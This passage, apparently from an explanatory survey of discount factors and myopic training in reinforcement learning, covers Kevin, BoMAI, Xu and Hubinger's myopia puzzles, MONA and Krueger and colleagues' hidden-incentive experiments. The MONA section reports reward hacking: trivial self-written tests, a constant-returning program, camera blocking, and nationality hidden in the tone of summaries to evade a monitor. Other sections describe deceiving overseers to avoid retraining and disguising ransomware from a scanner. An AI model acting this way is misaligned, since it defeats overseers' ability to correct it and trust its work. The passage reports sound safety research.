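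*GEM* describes this incentive as incompatible with GRPO, and notes that earlier work with GRPO tuned the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour. The incompatibility holds for standard GRPO, which gives each run a single undiscounted reward. Developers can avoid it by discounting the reward before GRPO compares the answers in a group, as Ayoub and colleagues did.

In *Kevin* (2025), Baronio, Marsella and colleagues applied γ between turns in another way. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In each run, the model wrote a kernel, received the test results and timings, and tried again for a fixed number of turns. An incorrect kernel scored 0. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference version, so one twice as fast scored 2.3.

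Baronio and colleagues had to solve a credit-assignment problem. If each turn receives only its own score, which is equivalent to γ = 0 between turns, the model gets no credit for a flawed attempt that leads to a fast kernel later. If every turn receives the best score of the run, a useless turn gets as much credit as the decisive one. They therefore gave each turn its own score plus the later scores, discounted by γ for each turn of delay. They compared this sum with a version that used only the largest discounted score, and tried both with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8.

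*Kevin-32B* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a blog post about the same model, gives an example run. The first kernel was correct but ran at 0.6 times the reference speed. The second ran at 4.27 times the reference speed, the third and fourth failed, and the fifth ran at 9.61 times. The table applies the different formulas to this run.

| Turn | Own score | Best score for all turns | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Largest, γ = 0.8 |
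| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.91 | 2.98 | 8.62 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 9.91 | 5.20 | 9.64 | 5.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.91 | 1.59 | 6.34 | 6.34 |
| 4 | 0 | 9.91 | 3.96 | 7.93 | 7.93 |
| 5 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 |

With the sum and γ = 0.4, the failed third and fourth turns get some credit for leading to the fifth, but less than the successful second turn gets. With the largest score and γ = 0.8, the third and fourth turns get more credit than the second.

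Baronio and colleagues expected the largest-score formula to work best because they want one very fast kernel. But the model trained on the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, although it did worse on the first turn. Training on the largest score with γ = 0.8 worked better when the model had fewer turns. They tested only two values of γ, so another value may work better.

The final model trained on runs of four turns with the sum and γ = 0.4. On 100 unseen tasks, with 16 runs of eight turns each, it produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of tasks, the same as a model trained on single turns. Its best kernels averaged 1.10 times the reference speed, compared with 0.85 for the single-turn model. The two models differ in both training episode length and reward formula, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of γ.

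A γ of 0.4 is far lower than the other values in this section, but it applies once per turn rather than once per token. A turn can be up to 16,384 tokens long, a limit the researchers later raised to about 22,000. Spread evenly over 16,384 tokens, the discount corresponds to a γ of about 0.99994 per token, though there is no actual discount within a turn.

The number of turns was fixed during training, so, unlike in the guessing game, the discount could not make these runs shorter. It divided credit among the turns and made the model's objective more short-sighted within the run. On the first turn, a point scored on the fourth counts for only 6.4% of a point scored immediately, so giving up one point then is worthwhile only if it brings more than about 16 extra points on the fourth.

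Baronio and colleagues treated each turn as a separate training sample, but each sample's return included scores from later turns, so the episode was the whole four-turn run. Judging the horizon by the length of a training sample would wrongly give a single turn.

In all these set-ups, γ changes only the weight of rewards inside the episode. A kernel failure a week later has no weight at any γ. Extending the episode from one turn to four did give weight to later consequences, because a first attempt now earned credit for the kernels that followed it.

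## Proposals to train with a discount factor of zero

The most direct way to write a short-sighted objective is to set the discount factor γ to 0. Some AI-safety researchers have proposed this because a system that ignores the future should have no reason to deceive people for a later gain. However, it may also have no reason to plan. MONA, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tries to recover the planning by having an overseer judge the long-term value of each step.

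### The argument for short-sighted systems

The argument has three premises:

- Deceiving overseers means giving up reward now to get more reward later.
- A system that gives later reward no weight has no reason to make that trade.
- Training with γ = 0 produces such a system.

Suppose a system under test could immediately gain 1 by pursuing a goal its developers do not share, but they would then notice and retrain it. If it instead behaves as they wish, it gains nothing now and 10 at the next step, after its release. With a discount factor of 0.99, behaving well is worth 9.9 to the system, so it waits until release to pursue its goal. With a discount factor of zero, behaving well is worth nothing to it, so it reveals its goal while the developers can still correct it.

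The button in *Open Problems with Myopia* is a model of this choice. An agent that refrains from pressing gives up 1 now to avoid losing 10 later, so Xu and Hubinger treat refraining as a stand-in for deception and look for agents that reliably press. Their standard example of a safe short-sighted system is one that imitates a person. An imitator that valued later steps might hand the person a very simple plan, because someone following a simple plan is easier to imitate. With γ = 0, it would gain nothing from doing so. (It could still copy the wrong thing. Xu and Hubinger imagine an imitator that sees someone buy paperclips and concludes that people want as many paperclips as possible.)

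The argument covers only deception that gives up immediate reward for more reward later. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear gets its high rating immediately, so γ = 0 does nothing to discourage it.

### Time-limited and episodic myopia

An agent with time-limited myopia values only the reward at the present step, as it would with γ = 0. An agent with episodic myopia values everything up to the end of the current episode and nothing after it. The table shows what each would do with a button that gives a reward of +1 now and −10 later.

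| | Penalty at the next step of the same episode | Penalty in the next episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-limited myopia | Presses | Presses |
| Episodic myopia, γ = 1 inside the episode | Refrains | Presses |
| No myopia, γ = 1 | Refrains | Refrains |

If every episode has only one step, as when a designer treats a whole answer as a single step, the two kinds of myopia are the same.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent with episodic myopia called BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). The design responds to the worry that a capable enough reward maximiser would do best by seizing control of its own reward and removing anyone who could interfere. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between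 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards in the current episode, so it can plan over many steps.

The safety argument is that BoMAI chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode and cannot affect the outside world until the operator opens the door. By then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode, so power in the outside world cannot increase them.

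Without the room, an agent with internet access and a long episode might gain power and use it to raise its reward before the episode ended. The room prevents this by keeping the agent from influencing the outside world until the episode is over and it can earn no more reward. But this argument does not cover the operator, who is inside the room. If misleading the operator would raise the reward before the door opens, the agent has an incentive to do it. Cohen and colleagues say that the operator is there to score tasks that no program can, such as proposing a research agenda, and not as a safety measure.

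BoMAI learns partly from a second person, a mentor, who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The mentor is more likely to take over when the agent expects to learn more from it, and the probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities the agent considers. A set large enough to guarantee this, such as all computable functions, is far too large for any real computer. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as a precise object to analyse and hope that practical systems can borrow its design.

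### Why a short-sighted agent might still hold back

Xu and Hubinger use puzzles to test the claim that an agent has no reason to deceive if it values only the present. In the original version of one puzzle, pressing a button gives the agent +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that takes its predecessor's choice as fixed always gets 1 more by pressing than by not pressing.

Now suppose the agent reasons that its predecessor ran the same program in the same situation and must have chosen the same way. If it presses, its predecessor also pressed, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor also refrained, and it gets 0. Refraining is better by 9, even though the agent gives the future no weight. Xu and Hubinger call this reasoning superrationality.

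The agent can have reason to refrain even if it is unsure that its predecessor thinks the same way. Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and q the probability that it pressed if this agent refrains. Pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10p and refraining has an expected value of −10q, so refraining is better whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.1.

Training may not produce agents that reason this way. A commenter on the post argued that policy-gradient methods favour pressing because they compare single actions. Selection among whole policies, the commenter argued, could favour refraining, which yields more reward over many episodes. The commenter cited work by Krueger and colleagues, who tested for such effects with γ = 0.

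In another version of the puzzle, pressing gives +1 now and −10 to every agent at a step later than 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. An agent that does not know its step, and assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, expects 1 − 10p from pressing and 0 from refraining, so it refrains if p is above 10%. A system that cannot tell training from real use is in a similar position and might deceive its overseers even if it values only the present step.

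Xu and Hubinger show the same mechanism in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the players' choices are swapped before scoring, so that when only one defects, each has an expected score of 0.5. Cooperating then yields 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector, so two purely selfish, short-sighted players both cooperate.

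A further version has two buttons. The first ends the whole run and gives the current agent +1. The second gives the current agent −1 and the previous episode's agent +10. A short-sighted agent might press the second button, even though the first seems better for it, if it thinks it might be a simulation that the earlier agent is running to decide whether to let its successor exist. Pressing the second button could then improve its chances of existing. In the case of deception, a newly released system might defer to the values of its past versions because it believes it would not otherwise exist.

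Short-sightedness also doesn't determine what a system's goal is, as with the agent whose only goal is not to press the button. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic is not enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger give the example of a system whose goal at each step is to do well in training, which would score highly without sharing any of its developers' aims. They consider this unlikely in practice, because such a goal is more complicated than most training objectives and they see no series of small changes that would lead to it with each change improving performance.

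They suggest a remedy they call "dumb decision theory". An agent that followed it would defect against copies of itself, never doubt which agent it is, and never give anything up for the sake of a simulation. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, meets most of these requirements. However, an agent that follows it would have a reason to rewrite itself to accept such deals, because agents that do earn more. Another commenter thought that controlling an AI system's beliefs this precisely would be about as hard as giving it the right goals.

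Xu and Hubinger also mention BoMAI, which plans using only the single most probable model of the world and so might avoid doubts about its own position. A commenter replied that this doesn't help if the agent is in a simulation according to that model.

### Training with γ = 0 does not guarantee a short-sighted system

In the puzzles, the agent already values only the present. Xu and Hubinger's distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition addresses whether training with γ = 0 produces such an agent.

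Suppose a strong chess player grades each of a program's moves as soon as the program makes it, and training uses a discount factor of zero. The program gets no credit for winning later. But the grades depend on where each move leads, so the program can score well by working out the next several moves. Training that rewards only the present step can therefore still produce a system that looks ahead. Similarly, developers first train language models to predict one token at a time, and the models learn to write coherent paragraphs.

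A system may plan ahead only to get a good grade now, without having long-term goals. But its grades do not distinguish it from a system that wants the long-term outcome itself. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith expects that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even if the episodes are short.

A reply under Xu and Hubinger's post went further, arguing that encouraging myopia through rewards for behaviour would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, without a better understanding of which solutions training tends to find. It said developers would probably need to influence a system's internal workings directly.

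### Replacing later rewards with an overseer's approval

With γ = 0 and nothing else, training gives a system no credit for opening moves, background research or any other step that helps only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), try to supply that credit without letting later rewards back into the objective.

These proposals target reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In multi-step reward hacking, the undesired strategy requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a program might first disable a sensor and later exploit the gap this leaves. A person who sees only the first step may not recognise the plan.

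MONA replaces the return with a score for each action a in a state s:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Nothing that happens after the action affects the sum. Farquhar and colleagues describe the optimisation as equivalent to setting γ = 0. They cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add r_A to each step's reward and then use a standard policy-gradient method.

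In chess, r_I would be 0 until the last move, and r_A would be a coach's opinion of each move. The program could learn a long plan if the coach understood the purpose of each move in it. It would get no credit for a move that the coach thought pointless, even if that move led to a win.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this method. If r_A is exactly the return that the best possible policy would go on to collect, the method finds the best policy for the original task. This result has little practical use, because an overseer who knew those values would already have solved the task. The second result is more useful. If r_A is the return that an expert would go on to collect after the action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can do better than a perfect imitator, which would only match the expert, because at each step it can choose the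 action that would lead to the highest return if the expert took over afterward, even if the expert would not have thought of that action.

The MONA paper proves which quantities an agent has a reason to influence when it takes an action. Under ordinary training, these include all later states and rewards. Under MONA, they are only the current state, reward and approval. The agent therefore has no reason to tamper with later approvals, but it still has a reason to mislead whoever is judging it now.

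### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues built small environments in which a known multi-step hack raises the reward. They used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solves programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests that a correct program should pass, and another model scores the tests for validity and correctness. It then writes the program and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes. The model can hack this reward by writing tests that are correct but trivial.

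The table shows an invented example, with the paper's weight of 0.1 on the score for the tests and without the penalty for long code.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Share of tests the program passes | Return for writing the tests, ordinary training | Return for writing the tests, MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA favours the varied ones by a small margin.

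The real runs showed the same pattern. After about 500 training steps, a model under ordinary training typically wrote the same test ten times. On a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality held-out tests. The researchers repeated both methods ten times.

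In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality (Welsh applicants accepted, English ones rejected) and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

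The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher, while the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not change, so only the ordinary model was using nationality. That model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

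The monitor had little effect. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a model to encode information covertly, but it is weaker evidence that pressure from the monitor caused this.

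The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The hack is to block the camera with one box and then push both in. Suppose the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 15. The returns are then 0.94 and 1.85, so an undiscounted agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera.

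Here the researchers varied how many steps the agent optimised over, and took the approval from a policy that behaved as intended. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but at some horizon it still performed well without blocking the camera. Without any approval, it also needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

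Another experiment started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. So the method can remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as steer the agent away from discovering it.

A planned experiment with two agents bidding in auctions was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how they bid under MONA.

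### Approval that depends on results

Basing approval on what actually happens avoids relying on an overseer's prediction, which may be wrong, but it can bring back the hack. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by approving each summary according to how well a separate, unchanging model decided the loan after reading it. Although training used none of the agent's own later rewards, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the other model took nationality into account.

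Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Restricts the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Rewards only steps whose use the overseer can see |
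| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Traders may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Same incentives as ordinary training, apart from anything the simulator leaves out |
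| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they built the approval for their main experiments that way. The order shows that γ = 0 alone does not make an objective short-sighted. If the reward at the present step already contains the results of later steps, a discount factor of zero does not remove them.

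### What MONA cannot prevent, and what it costs

MONA does nothing to prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In the programming environment, a model can write good tests and then submit a program that lists the expected answers one by one. The penalty for long code discourages this hack. MONA therefore depends on steps short enough for the overseer to judge.

MONA also does not guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step hacks. It stops training from rewarding the preparation for a hack, but it may not reward anything better. In a 2025 interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the model did not write trivial tests anyway, since these can be correct. Lindner answered that the model did not initially tend to write them and that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness.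 The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone. If trivial and varied tests had the same score in the table above, training with MONA would not reward one more than the other, and the outcome would depend on the model's habits before training.

Developers can lengthen the horizon to improve performance. The objective can count the rewards of the next M steps in full, instead of just one step, and then add the overseer's approval. This creates a sharp cutoff that moves with the agent, like the one that made Hutter's agent put off acting forever. A longer horizon can also make performance worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the step that looks best in the medium term is the worst in the long term. No value of M is a clean threshold for safety, since an agent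 that looks M steps ahead can still find a hack that takes more than M steps if preparing for it happens to be rewarded within M steps.

Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan they could not recover from. For example, a research agent might work for an hour and then have its approach judged, rather than work for a day and have only the result judged. He said developers typically already train chatbots on human preferences one response at a time, which is close to MONA.

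The main drawback is that a system cannot learn strategies whose value its overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the example was so clear. Lee did not dismiss the move when he saw it, and commentators soon understood it well enough to take it seriously. A panel of experts might have approved it. Filan thought that some of the new opening moves discovered by Go programs were better examples, because people see their point only after playing out about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that player. Lindner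 agreed it would be a good experiment. He expected MONA to reach well beyond human level in many fields, because people can recognise good research proposals that they would not have thought of.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people cannot follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still detect and fix. They argue for it partly because of the danger of training against a monitor. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches it. Ordinary training may then teach the agent to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer sees a reason to approve of it.

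The evidence for MONA comes from toy settings. Because the programming model was too good at the problems to improve, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly affected its learning. Lindner told Filan that he most wanted a realistic demonstration as a follow-up, and that he expected this to be much easier by 2025 than when the project began.

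### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. One of his arguments is that it has no special status, because any set of approval scores can be turned into an ordinary reward with the same best policy. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Define the reward as

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

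Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next state has an approval of 4, and γ is 0.9. The reward is then 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The best discounted return from the action is this reward plus 0.9 times the best return from the next state, or 1.4 + 3.6 = 5, which equals the action's approval. An agent that maximises this return with γ = 0.9 therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises approval with γ = 0. On this view, any safety in an approval-trained system must come from the scores and not from the short horizon.

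Defenders of myopic training accept the mathematics but reply that people are better at giving approval than rewards. A simple reward, such as one point for every berry collected, gives an agent a reason to gain power, because power brings more berries. A person asked to approve each step would refuse one that looked like a bid for power. Small mistakes in a reward can therefore favour disastrous plans, while small mistakes in approval usually do not. Ngo answered that approval has to follow results to train a capable system. An overseer who approves whatever seems likely to bring in more berries will also approve of gaining power, and one who would notice the problem could just as well lower the reward.

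Ngo also argued that the method puts too much work on the overseer. When an agent sends an email, ordinary training can reward it after the reply arrives, but under myopic training the overseer has to judge the email immediately. If the overseer waits to see the whole exchange before scoring each step, the agent can again be rewarded for a multi-step manipulative plan. The loan experiment supports this point, since the hack returned once approval depended on results.

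The usual answer is to make the overseer more capable than the system it judges. Iterated amplification and debate are meant to do this by having AI systems help a human judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) counts both among the major contenders. The case for myopic training depends heavily on whether they work well enough, which is an open question.

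Ngo's third objection is that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. In one of his examples, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, pictures a bestseller, and approves, without noticing that the book they are picturing is propaganda for AI. This approval rewards the start of a manipulative plan, even though γ is 0.

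Lindner accepted that such a plan could be the best policy under myopic training, but thought training was much less likely to find it. The system would have to stumble on a first step that the overseer already liked for the wrong reason. Filan described how this could happen gradually. A chemistry system accidentally makes a slightly intoxicating compound, the overseer expects to feel good and approves, and the next compound is a little stronger.

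Lindner and Filan agreed that approval goes wrong when the overseer can predict a plan's good result but not the harm done in reaching it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result gives the plan no credit, and one who foresees both the result and the harm rejects it. Lindner thought this combination rare for a person thinking a plan through, though he granted that a prediction market could produce it. Filan suggested that delegation could too. If a system proposes to set up a company or another program with a sensible-sounding aim, the overseer may correctly predict that it will succeed without being able to predict how. Lindner replied that such an overseer would in effect be approving the outcome in advance, and that the researchers had no general method for designing approval that avoids this.

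## When training rewards effects beyond the boundary anyway

A discount factor of zero and a short episode both limit the return that developers specify. Training can still favour behaviour whose benefits come later, because other parts of the process may compare policies over a longer period or carry information from one episode to the next. How far ahead training rewards effects depends on which later results it credits to which earlier behaviour, and neither the discount factor nor the declared end of an episode determines this alone.

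### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith uses "episode" in two senses. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's exchange with one user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update can respond to events after the last update, and it may be much shorter.

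The episode that developers define usually matches the period over which training rewards a model's effects when the environment resets and nothing done in one episode affects the next. But developers can draw the boundary in the wrong place, for example by calling the prediction of a single token an episode. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later positions in a text reuse computations from earlier ones. Training on a later token's error therefore also adjusts the earlier computations, and the model learns to prepare for more than the next token. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot is another mismatch, because its program bootstrapped across the time limit that ended each episode, counting the reward it estimated would come afterward.

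Carlsmith illustrates the distinction with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent. An agent that always takes gets 1 a day, while one that always gives gets 10 a day from the second day on. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even though the developers call each day an episode.

After talking to several researchers, Carlsmith concluded that at least some algorithms need not teach the agent to give, even though giving earns far more over the whole run. Suppose the agent gives on a random half of its days. Each day after a gift starts with a bonus of 10, whatever the agent does that day. Averaged over days with and without the bonus, giving scores 5 and taking scores 6, so a policy-gradient program makes taking more likely.

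Carlsmith was still unsure about this, because an unexpectedly good day might strongly reinforce whatever the agent did on it. In this simple case, the effect averages out. If the agent gives nine days in ten, the surplus on a good day usually makes giving slightly more likely. One time in ten it makes taking more likely, and that update is nine times as large because policy-gradient methods make larger adjustments for rarer actions. The updates cancel on average, leaving only taking's one-point advantage over giving.

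The result reverses if training compares whole agents, as a commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post had argued about their button.

| Comparison | Average score for giving | Average score for taking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single actions of an agent that gives on half its days | 5 | 6 |
| Whole agents that always give or always take | 10 | 1 |

### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. At each step an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

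| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 1/2 at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. An agent that maximises a discounted return should cooperate if γ is above 1/2 and defect if it is below. The researchers set γ to 0, so cooperation would mean that training had rewarded an effect outside the return.

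The policy was a single adjustable number that set the probability of defecting. Almost all agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues built a similar test for a program that only makes predictions, which has no γ to set. At each step the program predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. That guess adds about 0.25 to the average squared error at the current step and removes the first number's variance from the error at the next. The program did not learn to make this trade under ordinary training either.

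### Selection among copies

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed interval, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts technical settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues added it to the same policy-gradient program and kept γ at 0. They scored each learner only on its reward at the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated. Population-based training also often produced guesses above 0.5 in the prediction test.

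Once a learner's past actions determine its situation, a learner that defects with probability p earns an average reward of −p/2 per step. Learners that defect less therefore score higher, and selection copies them. Policy-gradient updates push learners toward defection, because at each step the previous action is already fixed and defecting earns more. Which effect is stronger depends on how strongly and how often selection acts. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals between selection steps allow more rounds of copying.

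The learners cooperate partly because selection counts reward over a longer span than the return does. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing the copying step with a second policy-gradient program, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was one step, so a longer span cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, and so is probably already collecting the benefit. In their example, there are five learners, no policy-gradient updates, and selection after every step. All five cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. The table follows the example to the end, with ties broken in favour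 of the lower-numbered learner once defection has spread.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
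| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 stays a cooperator |

A learner that defects gains reward for one step, and defection spreads to one other learner, but both defectors then fall behind and selection removes them. In the experiments, policy-gradient updates kept pushing learners back towards defection, so cooperation lasted only where selection was strong enough to offset those updates.

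### Cooperation without any selection

Q-learning sometimes produced cooperation without selection. With γ = 0, the agent's estimate for each action was the average reward it had received for that action so far. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate, except when it occasionally chose at random to explore. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in their main text.

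Their appendix makes the result look more fragile. Only 10 of 30 runs led to cooperation, and all 30 started from a special set-up. The researchers gave the agent one invented memory, in which it defected after a defection and received a reward of −1/2, and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without a set-up of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. When cooperation did appear, it could last at least 50,000 steps.

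Cooperation survives if cooperative actions follow earlier cooperation much more often than defections do. If both followed cooperation equally often, defecting would have the higher average reward by 1/2. To close that gap, the share of cooperative actions that follow cooperation must exceed the share of defections that do by 50 percentage points. In the cooperating runs, both actions had an average reward of about −0.07. By the reward table, about 93% of cooperative actions and 43% of defections therefore followed cooperation, which is the required difference.

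The difference can arise because the agent's actions come in streaks. The agent switches to defecting when its average reward for defecting rises above its average for cooperating. The first defection earns 1/2, but each consecutive one after that earns −1/2, so the average soon falls and the agent switches back. Unlike Xu and Hubinger's superrational agent, the Q-learner gives up an immediate gain without reasoning about its predecessor.

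A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this cooperation depends on learning that never settles. The paper studies value learning where rewards depend on the agent's overall policy as well as its chosen action. If the agent's estimates become accurate, its exploration fades out and it settles on one policy, then every action that policy takes must be the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Krueger and colleagues' game, only defection meets this condition, because it earns 1/2 more than cooperation no matter how often the agent usually cooperates.

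Krueger and colleagues never let exploration fade, so the theorem does not strictly cover their agents. Still, the cooperating agents' two estimates stayed almost equal, which fits learning that has not settled. Bell and colleagues also prove that in some environments such agents can never settle.

Cooperation between separate Q-learners has been easier to produce. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulated pairs of them in a family of prisoner's dilemmas. They cooperated over a wide range of payoffs, though they switched at random between cooperating and defecting. They had no memory of past play, so neither could deliberately punish the other. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners that remember past play can learn to cooperate if their initial value estimates are high enough.

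### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates in one copy, a different learner acts there next and collects the benefit, so cooperating no longer raises the cooperator's score relative to its rivals.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain programs. In all 30 Q-learning runs, it kept cooperation from becoming the usual choice. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, where the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because repeated copying fills a small population with near-identical policies, so a learner often inherits an environment from its own copy.

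Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to come back. The recommender, a small network trained to predict clicks, could raise its accuracy by predicting better or by changing users so that their clicks were easier to predict.

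Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with groups of 20 recommenders. When they selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection was associated with larger changes in users when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift. They considered it unsuitable here because the copies of the simulated audience become different over time, so a good policy for one may be bad for another. They had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify such an effect, but not how large the effect is on a real news site.

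### Memory that crosses a reset

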